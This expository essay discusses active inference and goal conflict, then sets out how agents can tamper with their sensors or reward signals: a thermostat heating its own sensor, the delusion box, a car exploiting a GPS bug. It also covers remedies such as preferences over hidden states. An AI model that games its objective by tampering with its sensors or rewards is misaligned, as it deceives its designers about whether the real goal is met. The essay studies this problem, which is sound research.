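Ngo's main criticism is that active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals within one agent, even though an agent's other goals are often the biggest obstacle to achieving a given goal. Economists can describe how two people bargain, bluff or betray each other, but Ngo knows of no comparable description of two goals inside an active inference agent. Ngo wants a theory that works at every scale, from the parts of a mind to companies and countries.

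The existing models can weigh goals against each other, but they assume that the precision given to each goal reflects its true strength. Suppose one part of a person predicts going to bed at 10 and another predicts midnight. If both predictions have equal precision, their weighted average is 11. If the second part triples its precision, the average moves to 11:30, so a part that could choose its own precision would gain by exaggerating it.

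Expected utility theory has trouble here too. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and form a joint agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, that agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight, or is indifferent to who gets it if the weights are equal. A defender can reply that any efficient bargain between them maximises some weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo answers that the loser of the toss has good reason to back out, and that both have reason to lie about their utilities beforehand.

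He proposes to treat an agent as a coalition of parts, each a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, and to give them three institutions:

- Prediction markets settle beliefs. Parts trade shares in claims about the world, so each can profit from what it knows best.
- Auctions settle actions. Parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns, so none should bid more than it expects to get. A market wouldn't work as well, because a part can profit from predicting one piece of a plan but must control every piece to carry it out.
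- Votes settle values, for which no later observation can show who was right.

Ngo calls these ideas half-formed and says he is confused about how minimising expected free energy works. He has no formal model of the whole arrangement. The auction's winners must also receive something, which brings a reward back into the design.

The vote comes closest to active inference. He favours drawing one ballot at random, so that an option with 60 per cent of the votes wins with probability 0.6. The vote defines a distribution over outcomes, and the agent can score a plan by how far its predicted outcomes diverge from that distribution. If Alice and Bob have equal votes, the target is an even chance for each, which a weighted sum of their utilities can't single out. But scoring plans this way doesn't stop either of them from voting strategically, so the voting rule has to deal with the conflict.

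### Heating the sensor

Many active inference models define preferences over observations, so an agent can satisfy them by altering its sensors. Suppose a thermostat plans by expected free energy in a room at 15 °C, and prefers a reading of 21 to one of 15. It can run the boiler, which has a 90 per cent chance of warming the room to 21 by the next reading, or it can switch on a small heating element beside its sensor, which makes the sensor read 21 while the room stays cold.

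| Expected free energy, in nats | Run the boiler | Heat the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a reading of 21, C = 4 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Prefers a reading of 21, C = 2 and 0 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Prefers a room at 21, C = 4 and 0 | 0.09 | 4.02 |

The thermostat heats its sensor under the stronger preference over readings but runs the boiler under the weaker one. Running the boiler has an expected information gain of 0.33 nats, because the sensor reading would then show whether the room had warmed up. The boiler's chance of failure lowers that option's score by 0.4 nats under the stronger preference and 0.2 under the weaker, so the information gain keeps the thermostat from heating its sensor only when the preference is weak enough. If the boiler were certain to work, its reading would provide no information and the two options would tie.

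Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They imagine a *delusion box*, a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can rewrite. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, for ever. They calculate that an agent whose average reward without the box would be r will use the box once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

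Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a goal defined by observations, or that seek to predict their observations correctly, will use the box too. The agent that seeks predictability uses it to make its observations easy to predict, as they would be in a dark room. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to avoid the box, because it learns little about the outside world from a signal it wrote itself. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. An active inference agent seeks both preferred observations and knowledge, so it may use the box or avoid it, like the thermostat.

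*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stops driving. In a grid world from *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, one tile lets the agent raise its reward signal to about 10^16. A fixed preference distribution at least rules out that kind of gain, since no reading can be better than the most preferred one. But an agent could still tamper with its sensor to get that reading, which for the thermostat is 21.

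A defender of active inference might say that evolution has given animals priors that make self-deception unattractive. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* calls this answer elegant but doubts that well-tuned priors are enough to prevent self-deception. Evolution would remove lizards that satisfied their preferences by numbing their temperature receptors. A newly built thermostat has no evolutionary history, so its designer would have to anticipate this failure.

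### Goals about the world itself

The table's last row shows the obvious remedy, which is to give the thermostat a preference for a warm *room*. Heating the sensor then scores far worse than running the boiler, because the thermostat's model predicts that the room would still be cold.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed the same remedy for utility maximisers, in which the agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model's hidden states. In one of his examples, three hidden switches run through a repeating cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and gains utility by correctly guessing the third. Hibbard proves that the agent won't overwrite what it sees, because it would then miss the slips and guess less accurately. He notes that this reason disappears if the cycle never slips, since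 an agent that knows the rules can then track the switches without looking. He presents the result as an example, not as a proof for agents in general.

The remedy depends on the model. Suppose the thermostat's model assumes that its sensor always shows the room's temperature. When the thermostat tries the element and reads 21, it infers that the element warms the room. Heating the sensor then scores 0.02 even under a preference for a warm room, and every later reading seems to confirm the mistake. A second thermometer across the room could reveal the error if the model allows that a sensor can be wrong.

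*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. That is true, but an agent is less likely to discover an error that makes its goal appear satisfied, because it has no reason to investigate, like the thermostat when its model represents the room as warm.

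Hibbard also points out that if an agent learns its own model, the designer can't name the model's hidden states in advance. The designer has to give a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope that the learned model will contain something that matches it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The designer therefore has to choose between preferences over observations, which are easy to specify even when the agent learns its model but are open to tampering, and preferences over hidden states, which are harder to fake but rely on the model being right.

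### What counts as an agent

Recent attempts to define agency through active inference leave this choice open. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) require that an agent's actions follow from its beliefs and desires, be rational given them, and be explainable by them. They define beliefs as probabilities of hidden states and desires as preferences over observations. They hold that an active inference agent is always rational given its model, and that apparent irrationality comes from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. By these criteria, the thermostat that heats its sensor is a full agent, because its action follows from an accurate belief and a clear desire, and anyone can inspect both.

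They measure degrees of agency by *empowerment*, the maximum information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. Before the rat's first move in their T-maze, left and right offer the same even gamble, so it has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After reading the cue, it can predict a different result for each of its three actions, and empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. Once the rat enters an arm, it can't leave, so every action has the same result and empowerment is zero.

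This measure of empowerment describes what the rat could do if it had no preferences. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that if one counts only the actions it would choose, a rat that loves cheese always has zero empowerment, because it always reads the cue and then goes to the cheese. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) has a similar difficulty, because an ideal optimiser loses its freedom under a definition of agency based on predictability. Empowerment therefore describes the control available to an agent with goals, but it can't identify those goals or show whether the rat wants the cheese or only the sight of it.
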